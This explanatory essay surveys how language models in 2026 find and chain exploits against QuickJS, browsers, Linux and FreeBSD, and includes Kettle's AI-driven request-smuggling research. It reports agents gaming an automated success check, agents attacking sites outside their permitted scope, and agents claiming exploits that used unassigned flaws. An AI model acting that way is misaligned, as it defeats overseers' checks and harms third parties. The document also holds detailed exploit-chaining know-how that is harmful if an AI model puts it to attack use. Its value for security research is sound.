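Maintainers can accept a flaw as serious before anyone knows how to exploit it. Taking over a machine usually means getting past several defences, and one flaw is rarely enough. During 2026 language models became able to build complete attacks. By October OpenAI's system could take full control of an ordinary Linux machine in hundreds of ways, provided the attacker already had an account on it. In April Anthropic had reported that all its attempts to break into Linux over a network failed.

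### Why the read comes before the write

Once the chat server placed its data at random, the attacker no longer knew what her 16 extra bytes would overwrite. Suppose the administrator setting could be in any of 65,536 places. If a wrong write crashes the server and every restart shuffles the memory again, she will need 65,536 attempts on average, and the owners will notice the crashes long before then. She needs only one attempt if she first uses the flaw that reveals the layout.

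If she wants to run her own commands, she faces more defences. Modern systems block data from running as code, so she has to reuse the server's own instructions, as in return-oriented programming. Many compilers add code that places a secret number, called a stack canary, beyond a buffer and stops the program if an overflow has changed it. If the server runs in a sandbox, controlling it doesn't give her access to the rest of the machine. A complete attack may therefore need three or four flaws.

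Most of the steps in a working attack are public knowledge. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 published exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and identified 64 recurring attack vectors, not far from the 50 primitives imagined earlier. The hard part is fitting these known steps to an unfamiliar flaw.

### Forty exploits for a small JavaScript engine

In January 2026, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* described a test in which agents had to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. An agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, so there was no published exploit to copy. Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. Agents using Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved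 all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Both models first used the flaw to gain a general ability to read and change the program's memory. They worked out how to do this by reading the code, debugging, and trial and error. Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan could check the results automatically. For example, QuickJS can't normally open a network connection, so an incoming connection proved that an exploit had worked.

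In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a specified text to a specified file. Heelan had removed every QuickJS function for accessing files or the operating system, and a sandbox kept the exploit from opening a command line. A shadow stack, which is a protected copy of the addresses that functions return to, blocked return-oriented programming. The standard C library keeps a list of functions to run when a program exits, and GPT-5.2 used this mechanism instead to chain seven function calls. The successful run took about three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

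Heelan warns that QuickJS has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. The exploit chains were new, but they relied on known gaps in the defences that human exploit writers also use, and none of them broke a defence in general.

The chains were almost certainly new, because nobody had known about the flaw, but any exploit for a zero-day is new in this sense. The seven-call route is a better candidate for real novelty. Heelan hadn't seen it before and couldn't find a description of it, though he suspects that professionals and contest players know it.

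### From 2 exploits to 181

Success on QuickJS did not at first carry over to a full browser engine. Opus 4.6, the successor to one of the models Heelan tested, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. When Carlini and colleagues had it try to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. In another 29 attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values being processed, but didn't complete the attack.

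The 181 successes are attempts that worked, not 181 separate flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences, which on a real computer would still confine the attacker to the part of the browser that handles web pages.

In the crash test on about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview gained complete control of the program's execution on ten separate, fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never did, and each reached the third of the five severity levels only once. Ten successes is a low rate, but Mythos Preview had only one run at each entry point.

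The most direct evidence of chaining comes from Linux. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen exploits in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to turn an ordinary account into full control of the machine. In one of them, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, and the second revealed the contents of an important record. The third allowed a write to memory that the kernel had already released, and the model arranged for a useful target to occupy that memory. This chain follows the same pattern as the chat server's, with one more read. Most of the flaws were still unpatched or only just patched at the time, so outsiders could check little of what was reported.

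People contributed more to some of the browser attacks. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found and combined the read and write primitives by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more powerful. One resulting web page let an attacker write directly to the operating system's kernel as soon as somebody visited the page.

The older Linux flaws are easier to examine. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, combining them with other flaws where necessary. One exploit started from a flaw that could change individual bits outside the memory it was supposed to use. The model arranged the kernel's memory so that one of those bits controlled whether a page was writable. The exploit could then alter the cached copy of a program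 that runs with administrator rights, as attacks using Dirty Pipe do. It took half a day and cost under $1,000.

Another attack started from a flaw that revealed one byte of released memory. Reading a byte can't give anyone administrator rights, but the model repeated the read at different addresses until it had enough information about the kernel to use a second, unrelated flaw. The work took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

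Both exploits need a permission that most hardened machines don't give ordinary users. They are also written for one build of Linux, and Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the kernel with different settings would break them. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* describes a similar limit in an exploit that Lee Jia Jie, a researcher at the security company Star Labs, developed with AI's help. That exploit relied on fixed memory positions and particular kernel features. Attackers who want to use such exploits widely have to adapt them to each version of the kernel.

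### A FreeBSD attack built from known parts

Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD's file server is the best public example of a model combining known techniques in a new way. It uses the 17-year-old buffer overflow that Fort's cheap models recognised, and it gives a stranger on the network full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody helped the model after they first asked it to find flaws and write exploits so that they could report the worst flaws first.

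The flaw resembles the chat server's missing check. The file server copies part of an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left. It checks the length but allows up to 400 bytes, so up to 304 bytes can overflow the space.

Two defences that would normally hinder the attack were missing. The compiler was set to add a canary only to functions with text buffers, and the programmer had declared this buffer as a list of numbers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise its kernel's position, so the attacker could predict where the useful instructions were without needing a read flaw.

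The server still rejected any message that lacked a valid identifier, which depended on the machine's identity and the time it had started. An attacker could try all 4.3 billion possibilities, but Mythos Preview found that another part of the server gave any caller the machine's identity and roughly when the service had started. That reply was an ordinary feature and was harmless unless combined with the overflow.

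The last problem was space. The attack used return-oriented programming and needed more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 of the 304 bytes were usable. The model therefore split the attack across six messages. The first five stored the pieces in unused memory, and the sixth used them.

Programmers had known for many years about overflows, return-oriented programming and servers that reveal too much information, but this particular flaw and the chain of steps used to exploit it were new. However, the chain needed only one real vulnerability and didn't have to defeat the defences that make other systems difficult to exploit. Carlini and colleagues call the exploit relatively straightforward. They also mention that an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the clearest advance was that Mythos Preview did it alone.

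Writing the exploit also established how serious the flaw was, because it showed that there was no canary to stop the overflow. A reviewer reading the code might have assumed there was one and given the flaw a low rating.

### Exploit benchmarks

In May Cheng and colleagues reported results on three benchmarks, two of them led by university researchers.

| Benchmark | Task | Conditions | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
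|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Take over V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using 41 patched flaws | Model received the patch; three trials in each of two versions of the test | 21 flaws | No other model succeeded with the same harness |
| ExploitGym | Run forbidden code using 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source projects | Two hours per task; optional defences off | 157 tasks using the assigned flaw, 226 in all | Opus 4.6: 15 and 36 |
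| SCONE-bench | Take simulated funds from 12 smart contracts | Attacks from after the models' training; eight tries | All 12, worth $35 million | Next model: about $20 million |

ExploitBench is the most informative test of chaining because it scores 16 intermediate abilities as well as the final attack. All the models could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later Claude models could also build exploit primitives inside V8's sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. Only Mythos Preview could regularly escape the sandbox. The benchmark reran each advanced exploit with different memory layouts, so a model couldn't succeed by hard-coding an address it had seen once.

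The published exploits for one of the flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's designers, and the writer of an earlier exploit had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. However, full success on this benchmark is like controlling one browser tab, and an attacker would need further flaws to control the computer.

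On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview successfully used the assigned flaw in 17% of the tasks. By June, according to CyberMaterial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5%, up from about 26% for its preview version. The two companies may have used different time limits and settings, so these scores don't show which model is better. On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview exploited all twelve contracts. That result is a better measure of skill than the dollar totals, which depend on how much money each contract happened to hold.

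### Nearly a thousand ways to take over Linux

OpenAI ran a much larger test in mid-October 2026. It had an unreleased model, apparently GPT-6 Cyber, search the latest Linux kernel for local privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run validated 948 of these flaws. The target machines ran a common desktop version of Linux, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* says that the exploit-writing agents faced that version's standard protections.

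One group of agents first chose the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports 5,034 such targets, with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. A second group searched them and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. More agents then tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724, or 75%, in 30 hours.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* describes the other 584 as false positives. But TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes only 3% of them to mistaken analysis by the model. Some of the rest may be real flaws that are hard to trigger on a test machine.

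According to Punto Informatico, 1,238 of the reproduced findings could lead to full control, and the agents produced 1,169 working exploits for these. Another 313 could leak information, and the agents produced 291 demonstrations for those. About half of the original candidates therefore led to a working takeover of the machine. Some exploits relied on the same flaw, and merging them left 948 distinct flaws.

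The October run cost $1,213,430 in API credits (the price of using the model), or about $1,280 per flaw. In July, OpenAI had produced 166 exploits of this kind with GPT-5.6 Sol for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. The October run produced almost six times as many for 2.4 times the money, so the price of each fell by more than half, even though it might have been expected to rise as the easier flaws ran out. OpenAI may have improved its harness between the runs as well as the model, so the better model may not explain the whole drop. These prices also exclude the cost of having people review every exploit.

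OpenAI compares the cost with contest prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 per exploit. At those prices, the 948 exploits in the October results would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million. But the prizes are high because such exploits have been rare, so no contest would pay that much for each of 948 exploits.

Most of the figures are OpenAI's own, and TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing". Linux's maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws by the time the ten-day project ended, which independently confirms a small share of them. If NDTV's figure is right, 588 of the 948 flaws, or about 62%, were previously unknown. The totals count individual flaws, so they don't show how many of the exploits needed a second one. OpenAI also claims that its agents used ten new exploitation techniques.

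In an early run, the automatic check confirmed that agents had gained administrator rights, but not how they had done it. The agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these used a different zero-day from the one assigned to gain full control. The same problem was more common in ExploitGym, where 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 successes didn't count as uses of the assigned flaw.

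An attacker wouldn't care which flaw an exploit uses, but maintainers need to know, because otherwise they might fix the flaw named in the report and leave the exploit working. OpenAI added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw. A simple test is to fix that flaw and run the exploit again. If the exploit still works, it must be using something else.

### Which defences only slow an attacker?

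Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that create friction from those that form a hard barrier. Friction makes an attack tedious, but an attacker can overcome it with enough work. A hard barrier requires something the attacker doesn't have and can't get by patience alone, such as a secret address or a second flaw.

The 200-byte limit made the FreeBSD attack more laborious, but the model overcame it by sending six messages. Linux has a similar defence that keeps some kinds of data in their own region of memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to put other data in memory the kernel has released. Mythos Preview got around it with a known but laborious method. Defences like these worked largely because expert time was scarce. Professional testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

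Carlini and colleagues count memory randomisation as a hard barrier, even though their model defeated it repeatedly. To get past it, an attacker needs a second flaw that leaks the memory layout, so its strength depends on how rare such leaks are. In one run, OpenAI's agents demonstrated 291 leaks. Randomisation offers little protection on a system with hundreds of suitable leaks, though it gets stronger with each one the maintainers fix.

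Other barriers block one route but leave others open. Their second example is the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, which attackers can get around with return-oriented programming. In Heelan's test, a shadow stack blocked return-oriented programming too, so GPT-5.2 went through the exit functions instead.

OpenAI also tried its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's contest for attacks on a hardened Linux kernel with fewer exposed features. Help Net Security reports that the system produced 21 privilege-escalation exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. If the two cost figures cover the same work, the hardening raised the cost per exploit by less than a quarter. The hardening may still have left far fewer flaws to find, but a small run can't show whether it did. The contest had accepted 26 such zero-day exploits in 2026, and Google hadn't judged OpenAI's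 21.

Anthropic's failures are the best evidence that barriers can hold. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layers of defence. Working remotely probably also made exploitation harder, because a remote attacker can only send messages and study the replies, while someone with an account can run programs, rearrange memory and test one guess after another. A remote attack did succeed against FreeBSD's file server, which had no canary and no randomisation in the relevant places. Stronger models have appeared since April, so the failures don't show that Linux would resist a remote attack now.

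An attacker can also build an exploit on her own machine, where failure costs only money. Heelan points out that moving through a company's network is different, because one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the attack. The 95% system described earlier could finish twenty steps by retrying, but it would probably fail if the first mistake ended the attempt. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* claims that agents can now remember what they learn about a system and connect its weaknesses over many sessions. That would make them better at choosing each step, but they still couldn't retry after being caught.

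OpenAI's researchers advise assuming that an attacker with enough resources and an ordinary account on a Linux machine without the latest patches can take full control of it. They recommend isolation tools such as Firecracker, which runs each program in its own small virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the kernel in that virtual machine still needs another flaw to reach the host computer.

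## Have language models invented new attack techniques?

Language models have come up with a few attack techniques that specialists say they hadn't seen before. Nearly all are variations on a known kind of attack. A model and an experienced researcher developed the broadest idea together. OpenAI has made the boldest claim, about techniques it has kept secret.

James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which sells website-testing tools, ran the most direct test of whether a model can invent a technique. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, a system he built to generate ideas for web attacks and try them on live sites.

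### Where does one request end?

A browser opens a web page by sending a request. On a large site, a front-end server usually receives every visitor's requests and passes them to a back-end server, which produces the pages. To save time, the front-end may send many visitors' requests down one connection, one after another. In HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol that many sites still use internally, both servers have to work out from the text where each request ends.

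Suppose the front-end reads an attacker's request as 100 bytes long, but the back-end reads it as ending after 60. The back-end will treat the other 40 bytes as the start of the next request, so the attacker's text ends up at the beginning of a different visitor's request. In the worst case, the site mixes up its responses and sends the attacker other people's pages, sometimes with the credentials that keep those people logged in.

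This is request smuggling, which Watchfire described in 2005. Kettle, who revived interest in it in 2019, calls it a desync attack. He chose the subject because he had spent four years on it and could tell an original idea from an old one.

He counts four kinds of discovery as new. The smallest is a trigger, an oddity in a request that makes the front-end and back-end servers disagree. A pattern is a more general way to cause disagreement, such as hiding a line of the request from one server but not the other. A class is a type of disagreement, for example when the front-end ignores the request's stated length and the back-end uses it. The last kind is a better method of turning a disagreement into a harmful attack.

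These distinctions are narrow. Even a new class of desync would be only a branch of request smuggling, and a trigger that works on one company's server is little more than a new instance. Kettle gives more weight to a trigger that works on several unrelated servers. He also treats an idea as only a lead until it works on a live site that someone else runs, because a model can easily read one server's code and produce odd requests that would fail in any realistic setup.

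### An idea the models couldn't have read

Before building the system, Kettle tested whether models could invent a technique. He used one that he had devised but never published, so they couldn't have learned it from his work.

The technique uses a back-end server's length limit to detect whether the front-end server rewrites parts of a request before passing it on, which an outsider can't see directly. Suppose the back-end accepts lines of up to 1,000 bytes, but rejects lines over 990 bytes if they contain a certain symbol. The front-end must be replacing the symbol with something ten bytes longer.

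Kettle first asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models how to detect a front-end server that changes its input. None of their answers contained the technique. When he then asked about one specific kind of change and ruled out an easy but often unavailable method, the success rate rose to 5%.

Next Kettle added a hint to the prompt, an older trick of his that had originally given him the idea. The trick compares how long a server takes to respond to an internet name of the maximum length and to one that is slightly too long. With this hint, the success rate fell back to zero. The models focused on the timing and missed the more general idea of using a limit to measure something. When Kettle repeated the test shortly before publication with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same hint raised the success rate to 30%.

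The test has weaknesses. Kettle doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 5% could be based on only a few answers. He also knew the solution when he narrowed the question, and a researcher looking for an unknown technique wouldn't know which easy answers to rule out. Still, the models sometimes produced an idea he had not published, and newer models could use a hint that had misled older ones.

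### Fifteen thousand scraps of text

Kettle calls the problem with the hint "context contamination", meaning that a model relies too heavily on whatever is in its prompt. Heelan's o3 experiment showed that extra code can cause a model to miss a flaw. Kettle's hint was a single sentence, too short to cause a shortage of space, but it made one familiar approach much more likely than all the others.

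The same thing happened when he asked for new attacks. He asked only for novel techniques and left the words "desync" and "smuggling" out of the prompt so that the model wouldn't just recall earlier work. Many of the results still looked as if they came straight from his own publications. The best were old ideas obscure enough for a newcomer to mistake them for new ones. Running the prompt 10,000 times would mostly have produced the same ideas.

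He solved this by giving the model a different piece of text each time. He took 138 published specifications for the web and email and cut them into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. For each fragment, the model had to invent one to five requests that might confuse a server. This produced 30,000 distinct candidate attacks, about two per fragment.

A fragment gives the model an unusual starting point but contains too little for it to copy a whole attack. One fragment, for example, was a sentence about data that a browser may send before it finishes setting up an encrypted connection. The model responded with a request that used a rare label from that feature without the parts that normally accompany it. The request caused a desync on exactly one site in the test, and that site had an unusual combination of servers.

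The most productive fragment mentioned a label for a response that contains several pieces of a file. Kettle says he would have paid little attention to it, because the label belongs in responses and desync attacks start with requests. The model put the label in a request anyway. The model's first, more elaborate design failed everywhere, but combining the label with a standard form of attack exposed more than 200 websites running several kinds of server.

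That attack fits the recombination argument well, since the label and the form of attack were both public. The fragment supplied a pairing that an expert would have skipped. However, Kettle reports no experiment comparing fragments with whole specifications, so we don't know how much using fragments contributed. Newer models made better use of his hint, which suggests that fragments may matter less in future.

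### From 30,000 ideas to 700 websites

The second stage tested the candidates on 30,000 live websites whose owners allow security testing. The system sent an ordinary request that always got the same response. It then sent a candidate attack over a separate connection and checked whether the response to the ordinary request changed. If it did, one visitor could probably affect another.

Unlike AddressSanitizer, which recognises only certain memory errors, Kettle's test can detect types of desync that nobody has described, because it doesn't specify what a contaminated response should look like. Later tests with known forms of attack show whether the result belongs to a familiar class.

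About 700 sites were vulnerable, a little over 2% of those tested. This figure measures the system's reach more than its originality, because a site would count even if an old trigger exposed it. Kettle lists about twenty of the more original triggers but doesn't say how many of the 700 sites depended on them.

The system also varies its candidates at random and combines them. Kettle says it would eventually try over a billion triggers on each site. Because he limits it to less than one request per second per site, that would take more than 31 years. Even with a fully automatic test, it therefore matters a great deal which candidates the system tries first.

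### What the system did alone

In the third stage, agents had to show that each weakness could cause harm. Kettle found the models' understanding of desync attacks "terrible". The models mistook the normal practice of sending several requests down one connection for a vulnerability, as badly trained human testers do, and explaining the mistake in the prompt didn't help.

Instead, he changed what the agents could see. He gave them a fake connection setting that did nothing, and he hid a signal that made them give up too early. The agents misunderstood the attack's usual name, so he replaced it with one he had made up. He also used ordinary code instead of the model to judge success. The agents found ways to cheat this check until he blocked them, and he says it then produced no false positives.

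The agents also needed limits on which sites they could attack. Kettle had led them to believe they were working in a simulation, and some then tried to break into sites they had no permission to test.

Kettle credits the system with one new method at this stage. The attack often failed because the back-end sent an extra response too early, so the front-end detected the problem and closed the connection. The only known remedy was to send a huge number of requests very fast. An agent suggested sixteen alternatives, and the system tested them all on every target. One worked, by making the back-end hold its extra response until the next visitor's request arrived. It was effective on every site whose back-end met one condition.

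This is probably the clearest case of a model inventing a technique without help. The agent proposed the idea, the system proved it, and it worked on many sites. Kettle chose the problem, though, and he also judged whether the technique was new. He never investigated why the other fifteen ideas failed, so some of them may have been better than the test suggested.

There is good reason to suspect the test, because a bug in it had hidden another discovery for months. The model had proposed requests that state the same length twice, but Kettle's software damaged them all before sending them. He noticed only after two of his collaborators, prompted by a related oddity on a Meta server, attacked a different company's login server. Once he fixed the bug, the system found overnight that the idea worked on most of a bank's public sites. While building its demonstration, it accidentally obtained one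 of the bank's long-lived access keys.

Kettle lists these doubled lengths as a new pattern that the system invented and proved autonomously. That fairly describes where the idea came from, but the system would have kept discarding the finding if a person had not found the oddity suspicious.

### From one anomaly to the next idea

Kettle calls the fourth stage the cascade. After each discovery he asks how to detect similar behaviour elsewhere, and whether its cause makes other attacks possible. He had always done this without thinking much about it, but the system's records convinced him that it was a crucial part of research.

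The best example began by accident, when a bug mangled one of the model's requests and the mangled request made an investment site reveal some of its memory. Kettle realised that his system must be causing many kinds of dangerous behaviour and ignoring everything except desyncs. He added a check for responses that mixed text with raw data, since these might contain leaked memory.

The check soon flagged a response with a strange block of data at the end. Kettle examined it by hand and found that the block was a second, compressed response to the same request. He thinks this may be a new class of desync, because it doesn't require the servers to interpret length differently, but he hasn't managed to exploit it. To look for an exploitable case, he added checks for a second page or a second set of headers inside a response.

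Those checks found that the model, given a fragment about stored copies of web pages, had not followed its instructions and had designed a different kind of attack, which made little sense. A random variation and a lucky choice of test message turned it into a trigger for a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used front-end program. The maintainers have patched the flaw, and it has a CVE.

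Randomness and the model's failure to follow instructions both contributed to this find, so a harness that rejected every off-topic answer would have missed it. But Kettle was the one who saw each time why an odd result mattered and changed the software to look for more. The model made 30,000 requests, but it was his decision to look for leaked memory that opened a new line of search.

He then tried to automate this step by giving the model the evidence for each finding and the fragment that had inspired it, and asking for possible explanations and any wider security implications. The model made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see himself. Telling it "You're not thinking big enough" helped a little. The new triggers it suggested led only to minor finds, perhaps because most of the good ones had already come from the specifications.

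### Shared-Parser Confusion

The same prompt also produced three broader ideas for attacks. Two remain theoretical. Kettle named the third Shared-Parser Confusion and considers it among the project's most important results.

It came from the label that had exposed more than 200 sites. The model wrote that the rule about the label was meant for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests. In some runs it generalized this to "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request".

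For example, suppose the chat server's messages to users can include a line confirming that someone is an administrator, and a single routine reads both incoming and outgoing messages. The programmers never meant to accept that line from a user. If the shared routine acts on it anyway, a user can promote herself by adding the line to her own message. Checking the rules for incoming messages wouldn't reveal the problem, because those rules don't include the line.

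In 2007 Shacham recognised that a trick with a few code fragments was a general method. The model similarly generalised from one case to a rule, which is more than filling a gap between known examples. But it reached this conclusion only intermittently, when a prompt required it to extrapolate, and alongside unproductive suggestions. Kettle recognised the conclusion's value and validated it. He writes that neither he nor the system would have discovered it alone.

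Kettle searched for earlier work to check whether the technique was new. The closest he found was a 2024 attack by the researcher Orange Tsai on Apache, a common web server. He considers the overlap partial, because Tsai didn't extend the idea to other servers. His comparison is informed but not neutral, since he is judging his own discovery and PortSwigger used lessons from the project in a product it sells.

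Whether it counts as a new class is harder to decide. Kettle describes it as an attack class in one place and an attack concept in another. MITRE already has a CWE entry for servers that interpret requests inconsistently, which would cover the desyncs found this way. The underlying mistake seems broader, since Kettle says it also explains why some servers obey an instruction to set a cookie (a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser) when that instruction arrives in a request. The evidence from several kinds of server is encouraging, but most of it concerns one label. The case for a new class would be much stronger if other researchers used different response features to attack unrelated programs.

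### Ten secret techniques for Linux

OpenAI's claim concerns exploits for the Linux kernel. Help Net Security reports that the company's researchers examined a sample of 166 and found ten techniques they had never seen. The outside specialists in kernel exploitation they consulted hadn't seen them either. OpenAI has withheld the details for safety reasons.

ENTER.CO reports that five of the ten are "data-only" techniques and one involves type confusion. A data-only attack changes a program's data without redirecting its execution, as when the attacker on the chat server changes the administrator setting. In type confusion, a program treats one kind of object in memory as another. Specialists have known about both families for many years, so at least six of the ten appear to be new methods within old families. They would still be a substantial addition to the 64 attack vectors that Hu and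 colleagues identified, although OpenAI may divide techniques more finely than Hu and colleagues did.

It isn't certain which model used the ten techniques. OpenAI's July run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits, the same number as in the sample, which suggests that the sample was that entire run. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, attributes the techniques to GPT-6 Cyber and the larger October run. July seems more likely, because the matching number is probably not a coincidence and a short news summary could easily merge two runs. If so, the older model had already produced the ten techniques, and the October exploits may contain more.

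Linux's maintainers can confirm the flaws by fixing them, but a patch doesn't show how an exploit used the flaw to gain full control. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account and on unnamed specialists. They also can't tell whether the techniques work on many unrelated flaws or only on the ones the agents devised them for.

### Known parts and human partners

A web attack called HTTP/2 Bomb is easier to examine. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* reports that Calif, the company that later found the Java flaw, discovered it with OpenAI's coding agent. The attack combines two older ways of overloading a web server. One makes a small request expand into a large amount of data in the server's memory, and the other keeps a connection open so that the server can't release that memory.

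Each half of the attack had been public for about ten years or more. Together they let one home computer tie up 32 gigabytes of memory on some servers in about 20 seconds. Calif says the attack works on at least five major web servers, including those from Microsoft and Cloudflare, and that existing limits on the size of the expanded data don't stop it.

HTTP/2 Bomb is a new technique made from two known ones, much as return-oriented programming grew out of earlier tricks. I count it as a technique rather than a chain against one program because it works on software from several makers. It is weaker evidence of invention by a model, because Calif's researchers were using the agent as a tool and it is unclear from TechRadar's account who first thought of combining the two methods.

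A Windows exploit from early 2026 involved even more human work. Elastic Security Labs' *Patch diff to SYSTEM* (2026) describes how a researcher used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the old and patched versions of the program that draws windows on the screen. The model identified a flaw within minutes, but using it to gain full control of the machine took many nights and weekends of prodding the model. The researcher reports several novel exploitation techniques from that work.

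He also says that much of the delay came from his unfamiliarity with that type of flaw and that part of Windows. This makes him a less reliable judge of novelty here than Kettle is with desync attacks. Kettle's models produced old ideas obscure enough to look original to a newcomer, and the same could have happened here. Heelan acknowledged that possibility for the seven-call QuickJS exploit.

### New to whom?

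The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Kettle's ruler technique shows why the difference matters. If a stranger had got it from a model in 2025, she could have searched everything in print, found no description and announced an invention, but Kettle would have known that it wasn't new. The model would still have been inventive in the first sense, because it would have worked out something that it couldn't simply have copied from him.

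As with a zero-day, nobody can rule out that someone already knew the technique and kept it secret. Even a respectable security company may save a technique for paid work or a contest.

Asking experts whether they recognise a technique helps, but a small group can easily miss private knowledge. Suppose one in ten kernel specialists privately knows a technique. If OpenAI asked five specialists at random, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none recognised it. OpenAI would have to ask 22 to bring that chance below 10%. Some who recognise a technique may also keep quiet, since admitting it would reveal what they or their employers can do. OpenAI's ten techniques were probably not all widely known, but a few could have been.

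Kettle's system stores the fragment behind each attack and the tests that followed, so a reader can see that the most successful trigger started from a sentence about responses. This makes it less likely that the model was repeating a published attack, though it doesn't rule that out. Kettle has also released the system's source code, so other specialists can run it and compare its output with what they know.

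For people who run websites, whether their defences cover a technique matters more than whether somebody already knew it. HTTP/2 Bomb got past limits that administrators had good reason to trust, and would have even if a few attackers had been using it for years. Some new techniques have a general remedy. Kettle advises sites to stop using HTTP/1.1 between their own servers, because the newer HTTP/2 clearly marks where each request ends. That would stop most of the model's triggers, including ones it hasn't yet produced.

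## Do language models create vulnerabilities nobody intended?

People wrote most of the flaws described so far, and models only found them. But models now write a large share of new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. Model-written code contains flaws nobody asked for. Nearly all the flaws researchers have measured in it are of known kinds, though some exist only because two sound pieces of code don't fit together.

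### Why a model repeats a mistake

A language model writes the code that seems most likely to come next, given its training data and the code already there. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) points out that the likeliest code isn't necessarily the best. If most public chat servers copied display names without checking their length, an assistant helping with a new chat server would tend to leave out the check too.

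Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in the summer it launched. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with an obvious but insecure way to finish it. Copilot completed these in 1,689 ways, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose risky situations, so 40% isn't the rate for ordinary code. They also didn't check whether the programs worked, compare them with human work, or look for flaws that span several files. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later study of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, 12.1% of which contained a weakness that a scanner could detect.

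Models also copy mistakes from the project they are working on. Sun and colleagues took real C and C++ projects, removed code at the site of a known memory error, and asked agents to write it again from a short description. They ran each of 20 such tasks in two versions of the project. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure, for instance because it kept a length check. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the version where the similar code was less secure.

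The effect was much weaker in 96 tasks that asked for a new web application next to existing ones. The agents didn't need the existing applications, and flaws in those applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points compared with an empty project. Existing applications with irrelevant kinds of flaw made little difference. The agents therefore seem to copy particular pieces of code rather than write worse code in general when the code around them is bad.

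When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents recognised the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it while writing. This figure covers only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag sound code. Sun and colleagues warn that every copied flaw can become a template for the next one. That is plausible, but they measured single contributions and didn't follow a project over time.

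### When the rule is in another file

Suppose the chat server admits people to a private room if their display names are on an approved list. This is safe as long as nobody can change a name. A programmer then asks an assistant to add name changes, and it writes a routine that works correctly and checks the length of the new name. Now any user can take an approved name and enter the room, because the access check relied on names staying fixed. This is the same kind of insecurity through composition as the filter and server that read message lengths differently.

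OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents for its users, had almost exactly this flaw. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026), which tracks catalogued vulnerabilities in AI-written code, links the flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenClaw was supposed to accept messages only from approved IDs, but it also checked senders' display names against the list. Anyone could therefore get their messages accepted by changing their display name to an approved ID. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw.

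Models do worst when nobody has written the rule down. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to rewrite the vulnerable function, the whole file or a large part of the project, following instructions that described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks.

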